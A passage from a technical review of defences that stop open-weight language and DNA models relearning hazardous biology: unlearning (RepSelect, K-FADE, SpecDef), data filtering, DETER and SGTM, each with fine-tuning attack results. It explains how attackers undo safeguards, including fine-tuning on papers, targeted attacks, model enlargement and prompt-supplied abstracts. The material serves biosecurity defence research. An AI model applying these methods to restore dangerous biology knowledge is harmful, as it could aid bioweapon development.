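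The unmodified model started at only 48.2%, and ten steps of fine-tuning took it past 60%. The closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.2% in the August 2026 replication, so fine-tuning may partly teach models how to take this version of the test. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning longest, but it has a different base model from the others, so its row is only a rough guide to how a never-trained control would behave.

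Since flattening looked unpromising, Rosati and colleagues tried the reverse with SpecDef, a method that makes the curvature enormous by stretching a few weight matrices. It also adds layers that compensate, so the model's outputs hardly change. When they applied it to the ELM model, fine-tuning wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried. SpecDef makes the weights very hard to train but doesn't remove any biology knowledge.

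They then proved that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. If the defender has stretched the matrices until the largest stretch is $M$, an attacker who makes the model up to $k$ times larger can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$. A stretch of 1,000,000 becomes 100 in a model three times the size. The defender has to keep multiplying the stretch to keep up, while the resources the attacker needs grow only in proportion to the size of the model. They also showed, under fairly standard assumptions, that changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit. They concluded that slowing down fine-tuning can help prevent accidental misuse but gives only limited protection against a determined attacker.

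This argument is weaker against a model that lacks the information to begin with. Such a model would recover slowly because it has more to learn, and reshaping its weights would not supply the missing facts.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue that high curvature doesn't ensure slow training, even before anyone attacks the defense, because the loss can still fall quickly where the slope is steep. Their method, BECON, combines uneven curvature with plateaus, which they claim makes unlearned models more resistant to relearning.

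### Choosing which directions to change

In June 2026, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offered a more specific explanation of why unlearning fails, along with much better results. They began with the way training changes a feed-forward weight matrix $W$, which is a sum over tokens:

$$\Delta W=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. They ran hazardous biology text through Llama-3.1-8B and found the directions in which $a_t$ varied most. These were not specific to hazardous biology, since the top 50 also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on the retain set and corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the". The narrow technical content was in directions in which $a_t$ varied much less.

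They then simulated a short fine-tuning attack to see which directions it changed. Within the set of directions they analysed, 34% of the attack's changes fell in the top 50, as did 33% to 41% of the changes made by the existing unlearning methods. So unlearning had mostly changed the same directions that fine-tuning changes, which would explain why it is easy to reverse and why it damages general ability.

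RepSelect avoids those directions. It first trains a small temporary add-on that draws out the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, then adds up the gradient over the whole forget set. From this it extracts the 512 strongest directions $v_i$, with strengths $\lambda_i$, and shrinks each one:

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i .$$

If the weakest direction has strength 1 and keeps its full size, one with strength 10 keeps 10% and one with strength 100 keeps 1%. The method scales the output gradients $g_t$ the same way, makes a single change to the weights and discards the add-on. Only about 6% of this change falls in the top 50 directions. One run takes 5 to 20 minutes. Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs made the model forget more at first, but the forgetting held up less well under fine-tuning.

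They tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five kinds of material to forget. For biology, they used 189 WMDP-Bio questions with short answers and wrote three sentences stating each fact. After unlearning all of these facts, they fine-tuned the model on the sentences for half of the questions and tested it on the other half, following Deeb and Roger. They made ten passes over the data and reported the worst result for the defender. They also tried an attack designed against RepSelect, which concentrated on the directions RepSelect had changed. The scores are the average probability per token that the model gives to the correct biology answer or, in the last two rows, to a harmful reply about animal abuse.

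| Model and material | After unlearning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

In all 15 combinations of model and material, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability after fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times (median 10) that of the best of five competing methods, including RMU and NPO. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

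The biology result is impressive, but the ratio makes it look better than it is. To keep the comparison fair, Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. On Llama, NPO and RMU reached that limit before they had removed much biology, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The comparison mainly shows that RepSelect removes more knowledge for the same damage.

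The animal-abuse results are a better test of durability, because on Llama the competing methods did about as well as RepSelect before fine-tuning but lost nearly all of their effect afterwards. RepSelect still reduced probability by about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues note that this would compound, so a 50-token reply would have about 0.1% of its original probability ($0.87^{50}\approx0.001$). That assumes the reduction is spread evenly across the tokens, but it may come mostly from a few of them.

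Showing the models five worked examples also failed to restore the biology knowledge. The unmodified Llama scored 0.517 on this test, and the RepSelect version scored 0.001. A score this close to zero probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers.

The fine-tuning data were also very limited, at 282 short sentences. That is enough for Deeb and Roger's test, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to fine-tuning on a large collection of biology papers, which a serious attacker would probably use.

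There is a particular reason to want that test. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a slightly different version of RepSelect, which takes its directions from the retain set and shrinks them more strongly. They show that it approximates the update

$$\Delta W\propto\Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla_W\mathcal{L}\;\Sigma_a^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the inputs and output gradients vary on retain data. Another group had already used nearly the same update, and fine-tuning reversed it.

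### Applying the removal again

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, looked for the small change to the weights that makes the forget set least likely for a given amount of disturbance to everything else. The answer is to multiply the gradient of the forget loss by the inverse of a matrix $G$:

$$\delta\theta\propto G^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

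$G$ measures how strongly each direction in the weights affects the model's outputs on the retain set, so unlearning makes only small changes to the directions that ordinary text depends on. The full matrix is far too large to store, so their method, K-FADE, approximates it with two smaller matrices for each layer. This approximation leads to the same form as the equation above.

K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 64.3% to 30.1% and its MMLU score from 58.4% to 57.2%. It also changed the model's replies to ordinary instructions less than RMU did. But 200 steps of full fine-tuning on biology papers restored nearly all of the lost WMDP-Bio performance, even when the papers were harmless. K-FADE withstood fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better than RMU and ELM did. McKinney and colleagues say that K-FADE doesn't protect open-weight models.

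K-FADE's failure under fine-tuning doesn't refute RepSelect, because K-FADE changed only four early layers, its forget set was whole papers instead of short statements, and the published RepSelect results come from the version that takes its directions from the forget set. But the two methods are similar enough that RepSelect needs to be tested against the kind of fine-tuning that defeated K-FADE.

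McKinney and colleagues found a different use for their update. Unlearning produces a difference between two sets of weights, and a developer can save that difference and add it again after someone has fine-tuned the model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}}).$$

This lowered the WMDP-Bio score again, even in models that had just been trained on part of the forget set. It worked much better with K-FADE's update than with those of RMU or ELM. It also takes very little compute, since it needs only one addition per changed weight and no further training.

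A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can add the saved difference after every fine-tuning run, before it gives the customer access to the model. The company trains the model on its own servers and the customer never holds the weights, so the customer can't skip this step. Once the weights are public, whoever fine-tunes the model decides whether to add the difference, and someone who wants to restore the biology knowledge has no reason to do so.

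## Models that never saw the biology data

Developers can filter biology out of the training data so that there is no biology knowledge to remove later. Filtering takes far more compute than pruning because the model has to be trained from scratch, but it also produces a model that never saw the biology data, a control that most studies of pruning and unlearning lack. If a pruned model relearns biology no faster than a filtered one, pruning has slowed relearning as much as removing knowledge can.

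In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, some on a full dataset and others on the same data with most of the text related to hazardous biology removed. The models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens, so any large difference between them should come from the filtering. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why such controls are rare.

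### How the filter chose documents

Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more academic papers and worked instructions. The web text alone contained about 410 million documents. Running a large language model over all of them would have been very expensive, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter.

The first stage is a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, and the researchers kept the 6,178 most specific to those papers. A simple program then searched every document and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents passed without a further check.

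In the second stage, a small text classifier reads each flagged document and scores how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold so low that a score just above 0.01 out of 1 was enough to remove a document. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The filter had two main versions. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter does the same for the web documents but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%.

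On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant (its precision). Its precision on ordinary web text was probably much lower, because relevant documents are rarer there. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two stages together would have removed 0.94% of the web documents. If those were the only relevant web documents, about eight in nine of the ones the blocklist removed were harmless.

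At its low threshold, the classifier also wrongly removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting C# code. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the filters probably have high false-positive rates, and they didn't measure the error rate on the real training data. The 98% recall comes from a test set made up largely of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, so the filter may miss more relevant material in other kinds of text.

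Many of the documents the filter removed were about biology but had no obvious connection to weapons, such as a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease. A filtered model may therefore know less ordinary medicine than its general scores suggest. The researchers tested the models on high-school and college biology but left out virology because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio, so the results don't show how much harmless virology the models lost.

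### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio without showing the options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

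A score of 40% looks high for a model that never saw the material. To find out how much of that score came from guessing, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other language models only the answer options. All three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The second row excludes those questions.

The third row gives results from a harder version of the test. The model sees only the question, and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four possible answers, adjusted for length. The model can't compare the options, so most of the usual test-taking tricks don't work. Both filtered models scored close to chance.

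The filtered models might have scored badly because the filter removed examples of biology tests, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. To test this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after applying the blocklist. Both gained about 2 points on the second version of the test, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

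Filtering had little effect on general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. The weak filter barely lowered it and raised the average of the four tests, mostly because of one reading comprehension test. That gain is probably luck or a side effect of changing the data mix.

However, even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. It scored only 11 points above chance on the hardest version of the test, and O'Brien and colleagues had stopped adding training data once it passed 50% on the full benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scored 72.4% on the full benchmark. A stronger model might infer more of the missing biology from the remaining training data.

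A result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) suggests that filtering only some of the biology data out of a strong model's pretraining may achieve very little. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology-related data in pretraining for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI expected it to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such reduction, but its biology scores were in line with its general ability. However, OpenAI didn't train an otherwise identical model for comparison, and reducing the share of biology data is a weaker measure than removing nearly all the relevant documents.

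### Three hundred million tokens of biology

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on 24,453 biology papers, including those experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards.

All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from EleutherAI, which led the study, explains that this was the criterion for calling them tamper-resistant. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and hopes only that it will be enough against people who can't get much data.

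For comparison, the researchers applied two safeguards to the finished unfiltered model. The first, circuit breaking, is similar to RMU and trains the model so that its internal vectors on hazardous text point in directions unrelated to the original ones. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the internal vectors to draw out unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

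Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave lower scores when the model couldn't see the options. After fine-tuning, the two methods differed greatly. A little fine-tuning returned the circuit-breaking model to the level of the unfiltered model, and even training on Wikipedia text undid the safeguard. The same Wikipedia training didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, which is the expected result if they never learned the material.

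The 10,000-step figure is harder to interpret because it depends on the attack as well as the model. Rosati and colleagues needed only 126 steps to take a filtered model past 60% on WMDP-Bio, and other researchers directly challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in October 2026. O'Brien and colleagues reported the average of four fine-tuning runs, not the best one, and they say a different attack could probably recover more knowledge from their models.

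A model's score can also rise without the model learning facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers so that their technical content was false, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. They hoped that false beliefs would make the true facts harder to learn later. Instead, the training often raised the filtered models' scores. False papers can't have taught the models correct answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to the vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning on the real papers may have the same cause.

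Even on a favourable reading, 305 million tokens is a small obstacle, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens each model saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues likewise argue that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand for little extra cost.

Some researchers think an attacker's main bottleneck is data. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, and assembling dangerous material would presumably require more expertise. The argument is reasonable, but that money also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. Nobody has measured how the quality of the papers affects how much a filtered model learns from them.

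### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering biology out of the training data can't prevent a model from using biology information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in its prompt. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

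This matters because many language models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person with the same search tool could find the paper directly, so the model would add little. That is true if the person only needs to find one sentence, but it is less reassuring if they need help understanding the paper or combining it with others.

Circuit breaking does better here because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever that text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. They were also more resistant to worked examples and to direct changes to their internal vectors. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

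The ability to use supplied information could be an advantage in a closed model. The provider could train the model without hazardous biology data and connect it to a restricted database only for trusted researchers. Pruning would allow the same arrangement if it removed facts but left the model able to reason about them.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. They think it fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, because these don't depend on particular documents. Other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. When O'Brien and colleagues tested one such model, it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart and much more vulnerable to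 worked examples of harmful replies.

### Viruses missing from a DNA model

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces one such model, Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. It predicts the next DNA letter (A, C, G or T) from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. People can use it to generate new sequences or estimate whether a mutation will damage a gene.

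Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes this as a safety restriction. The model's weights are public, so anyone can try to fine-tune it on the missing data.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to measure how well the exclusion held up in the 7-billion-parameter version. In the first test, they fine-tuned the model on some viruses and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on related viruses they had held back.

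The result depended on how closely the held-out viruses were related to the training data. When the held-out virus was a species from the same genus, perplexity fell within 50 steps to the level of harmless DNA from the model's original training, which took less than an hour on one graphics card. When the researchers held out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family, still above the level for harmless DNA. In the other family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

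The second test was whether the model could predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories had already measured how well thousands of mutated viral proteins worked, and Wei and colleagues compared the order of those measurements with the order the model predicted. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a mutation's two ranks and $n$ is the number of mutations. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no relationship gives about 0. The researchers ignored the sign and averaged over 16 sets of measurements.

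Evo 2 initially scored 0.034, which is nearly useless. After 2,000 fine-tuning steps, which took 29 hours on one graphics card, it scored 0.164. That was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses from its training data.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the gap, but the gap was small, and the unfiltered model was also bad at the task. As a rough estimate, the predictions account for less than 3% of the variation in rank, since squaring the correlation gives $0.164^2 \approx 0.027$. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the study, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call such correlations far too low for reliable malicious use.

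Wei and colleagues also looked for signs of the excluded knowledge in Evo 2 before any fine-tuning. They trained linear probes, like those Li and colleagues had used on RMU, to estimate mutation effects from the model's internal vectors. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.159, nearly as high as fine-tuning had achieved. Another probe predicted how lethal different influenza A strains had been in mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46.

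The researchers conclude that the model picked up relevant knowledge despite the filtering. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its success comes from the labels rather than the model. To allow for this, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with no special training on DNA. Evo 2's best result on mutations was 53% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama at about 0.10. On lethality, Evo 2 was 77% higher, which puts Llama at about 0.26.

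A model that had never specialised in DNA therefore achieved more than half of each correlation. The rest probably reflects something Evo 2 learned about biology. The lethality result covers only one type of virus and 332 test examples, and its value of 0.46 is somewhat inflated because it was the highest across all the model's layers.

### Why DNA and text may behave differently

There are good reasons to expect filtering to work better for text than for DNA, though concluding that it works for one and fails for the other may go too far. A fact in a biology paper may be close to arbitrary, like the founding year of an organisation, and a model that never read it can't work it out. A viral genome is easier to infer from other data, because related viruses descend from a common ancestor and still share much of their sequence. A model that has learned one can therefore partly predict another.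 This fits the finding that fine-tuning transferred easily between species and poorly between genera.

Some regularities probably extend much further. Proteins have to fold and function in any organism, and viruses rely on the machinery of the cells they infect. A DNA model trained on animal and bacterial genomes may therefore learn some things that also apply to the viruses its developers left out. Even if they remove every sequence from a dangerous group, the model may still be able to make rough predictions about that group.

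But the two studies also measured different things. Wei and colleagues mostly measured how well Evo 2 predicted sequences, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well their models answered specific questions. A model's loss on biology papers can fall long before it can answer difficult questions, so filtering might have looked much less durable in text models too if O'Brien and colleagues had measured loss.

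### Training against a topic during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether a developer could do better than filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted topic while it learned everything else. They measured loss, and their filtered language models caught up very quickly.

They used medicine as the topic because small models can learn a measurable amount of it. They removed the most medical documents from a collection of educational web pages until they had taken out 20% of the tokens. The most medical quarter of that material then served as a forget set. Most of the time, the model trained normally on the remaining documents. Once every 50 steps, it took one step in the opposite direction on medical text:

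$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}}(\theta).$$

The plus sign replaces the minus sign of ordinary training, so these steps make the model worse at predicting medical text. The constant $c$ sets their size relative to the normal steps. This technique, called gradient ascent, often damages general ability when it is used to make a finished model unlearn something. During pretraining, the ordinary steps in between can repair that damage.

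The researchers then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers and counted how many tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table shows the results for their largest models, which have just over 1 billion parameters. The two middle columns show how much worse the models were before fine-tuning than the unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to test questions.

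| Method | Added loss on medical answers | Added loss on biology answers | PubMed tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone. It also did less damage to biology than RMU or token filtering, which hides individual medical words and phrases instead of removing whole documents. It had very little effect on general text.

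The RMU row shows that a worse score after removal doesn't mean the knowledge is harder to restore. RMU made the model worse at medicine than DETER did, yet the model recovered with about a fourteenth of the fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found something similar when they changed how DETER kept its running averages of past gradients, which modern training uses to adjust each step. When the ordinary and reversed steps shared one set of averages, the suppression looked much stronger, but nearly all the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Keeping separate averages prevented this and greatly reduced the damage to biology.

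DETER's advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4, 14 and 20 times at the larger sizes. The settings changed slightly for the largest model, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the others. The number of tokens needed after filtering alone stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 million at every size. Starting the suppression later in pretraining made the models even more resistant, but at 521 million parameters it also did more damage to biology.

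These results make it harder to use filtering as a standard for comparison. A model trained with DETER is harder to teach medicine than one that never saw most of the medical documents. This may be partly because the filtered model still learned some medicine from the remaining documents, while DETER's reversed steps counteracted such learning. But the reversed steps may also have left the weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn, whatever the model knows. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The same question applies to the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, which also relearned more slowly than its control.

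The absolute numbers are also small. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning averaged about 6,000 tokens, so 2.09 million tokens is around 340 papers, compared with about 16 after filtering alone. Those 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. Every method in the study eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss.

On test questions, however, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered model after a longer round of fine-tuning, though by then it did no worse than the model trained with token filtering. This is some evidence that the extra resistance extends to answering questions.

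Nobody has tested DETER on hazardous biology. The factor of 20 may not carry over, because medicine is a huge subject that appears all over the web, while the knowledge that worries biosecurity researchers is narrower and more specialised. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and none was larger than about 1 billion parameters. They also didn't compare DETER with SGTM, which lets a model learn the unwanted topic during pretraining but steers it into parameters that the developer can delete.

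## Training biology into a removable part of the network: SGTM

A developer can also choose a small group of weights before pretraining, steer the model's biology knowledge into them as it learns, and set them to zero afterwards. This form of pruning avoids the hardest step in pruning a finished model, which is finding the parts that matter for biology and for little else.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

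In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method in which the whole network reads each text but only chosen parts learn from it. They add a factor $\alpha$ to the chain rule, which training uses to work backwards from the loss to the weights:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial \mathcal{L}(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

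Here $v$ is a quantity inside the network, such as a neuron's activation, and the sum runs over the quantities $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. The developer sets $\alpha$ for each text $z$. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops the learning signal from passing back along that connection, without changing the model's prediction.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they masked the gradient so that it passed through only one entry of the vectors sent between layers. After training, that entry was also closely linked to Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, although they hadn't masked the gradient for those words.

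They then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training they deleted those neurons, repaired the model with a little general web text, and briefly trained it on two of the biology papers that accompany WMDP-Bio. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion.

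| Text | After deletion | After repair and training on two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Biology papers, ignoring the 20 chosen words | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons hurt performance on general text even more than on biology, so the rest of the model evidently relied on them heavily for general text too. The repair fixed most of that damage but left a clear gap in biology, which extended beyond the chosen words. However, retraining on two papers is a very small attack, and the experiment had no control model that had never been trained on the material. Cloud and colleagues included such a control in a smaller test on children's stories. When every story was labeled correctly, data filtering withstood retraining best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once they accounted for its general damage to the model.

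### What SGTM changes

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The developer reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for biology, then sorts the training text into three groups.

| Text | Weights used to read it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Biology weights only |
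| Labelled as something else | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

At the end of training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero. The step in the middle row prepares the model for this by making it predict some ordinary text without those weights, so it can't come to depend on them for general ability. The virology experiment had no such step, which probably explains why deletion did so much damage there.

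SGTM also blocks learning at a different point. The earlier method blocks the signal at the activation, which stops the incoming weights from learning. But the signal reaches the outgoing weights before it reaches that block, so biology text can still change them. The block also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which distorts what the biology weights there learn. SGTM computes all the gradients normally and only then discards those for the general weights:

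$$\big(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{bio}}}\mathcal{L},\;\nabla_{\theta_{\text{general}}}\mathcal{L}\big)\;\rightarrow\;\big(\nabla_{\theta_{\text{bio}}}\mathcal{L},\;0\big).$$

When Shilov and colleagues used the earlier method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model finished training with about the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through.

### Biology that slips through without a label

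The main argument for SGTM over the simpler option of leaving out text labeled as biology is that labels are never complete. If a filter misses a biology document, the model learns from it normally. With SGTM, much of what the model learns from that document may still go into the biology weights.

Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once labelled papers have trained a biology neuron to respond to viral proteins, for example, an unlabelled page about a virus will activate it too. The neuron helps to predict the page, so less error remains for the general neurons to learn from. It also gets a larger update than they do because it is more active. Absorption requires the biology neurons to be active on unlabelled text. It did not appear in DEMix, an older design in which each topic has its own sub-network and only one runs at a time.

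Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They measured how strongly each text would change a group of weights relative to the size of those weights. Without any masking, Spanish stories changed the Spanish weights much more than English stories did, which fits the absorption explanation. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Update size therefore doesn't explain why so little Spanish ended up in the general weights, and the researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

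To put a number on what gets through, they compared each SGTM model with ordinary models that had seen varying amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}.$$

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage for data filtering is 100% by definition, since the model trains as usual on every document the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

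These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for biology. English and Spanish use mostly different words, while a hazardous virology paper and a harmless one share most of theirs. The missing labels were also random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, possibly the ones that activate the biology neurons least.

Shilov and colleagues may also have underestimated leakage because of how they measured the loss. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises the loss by more than the lost knowledge justifies. In most of their experiments, they corrected for this by adjusting the model's output for each token, but they didn't do so when measuring leakage. A higher loss corresponds to training on fewer Spanish tokens, so it gives a lower leakage figure.

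### A Wikipedia model without its biology

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on the 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. In each of the model's 16 layers, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Based on the dimensions in the paper, these contain about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

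They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often contain some biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into differences in training compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, fitted the curve $\mathcal{L}=aC^{-b}$ relating loss to training compute $C$, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model would have needed 5% less compute than was actually used.

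| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is modest, at 5% in this analysis and 6% elsewhere in the paper. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the training steps freed by filtering to train on more general text. SGTM therefore did about as well on general knowledge as the weak-filter model would have with 14% less compute.

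The finished SGTM model knew considerably less medicine and chemistry than the finished weak-filter model, which had already lost nearly all the biology. Shilov and colleagues point out that SGTM still offers a better trade-off, because at any given loss on neighbouring subjects, its biology loss was higher than that of either filter. Whether removing the last few per cent of the biology is worth the extra damage to other subjects depends on how much a larger model could do with the biology that a filter misses. The researchers think it could do a lot, because larger models learn more from each example.

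### Ninety-two million tokens to relearn it

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other Wikipedia text until their biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. They also applied RMU to the unfiltered model and fine-tuned the result in the same way. The last column compares the amount of biology text each model needed with the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the corpus.

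| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Share of the corpus's biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

This is the most encouraging result so far for deleting weights. The SGTM model was trained on all the biology articles, yet after the deletion it needed as much biology text to recover as a filtered model, which was trained without them. The RMU model needed only a seventh as much. The filtered models are imperfect controls, though, because articles on other subjects also contain some biology.

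The small lead over the weak filter is little evidence of a real difference. Every step count in the table is a multiple of 25, so the difference between 325 and 350 may be a single measurement interval.

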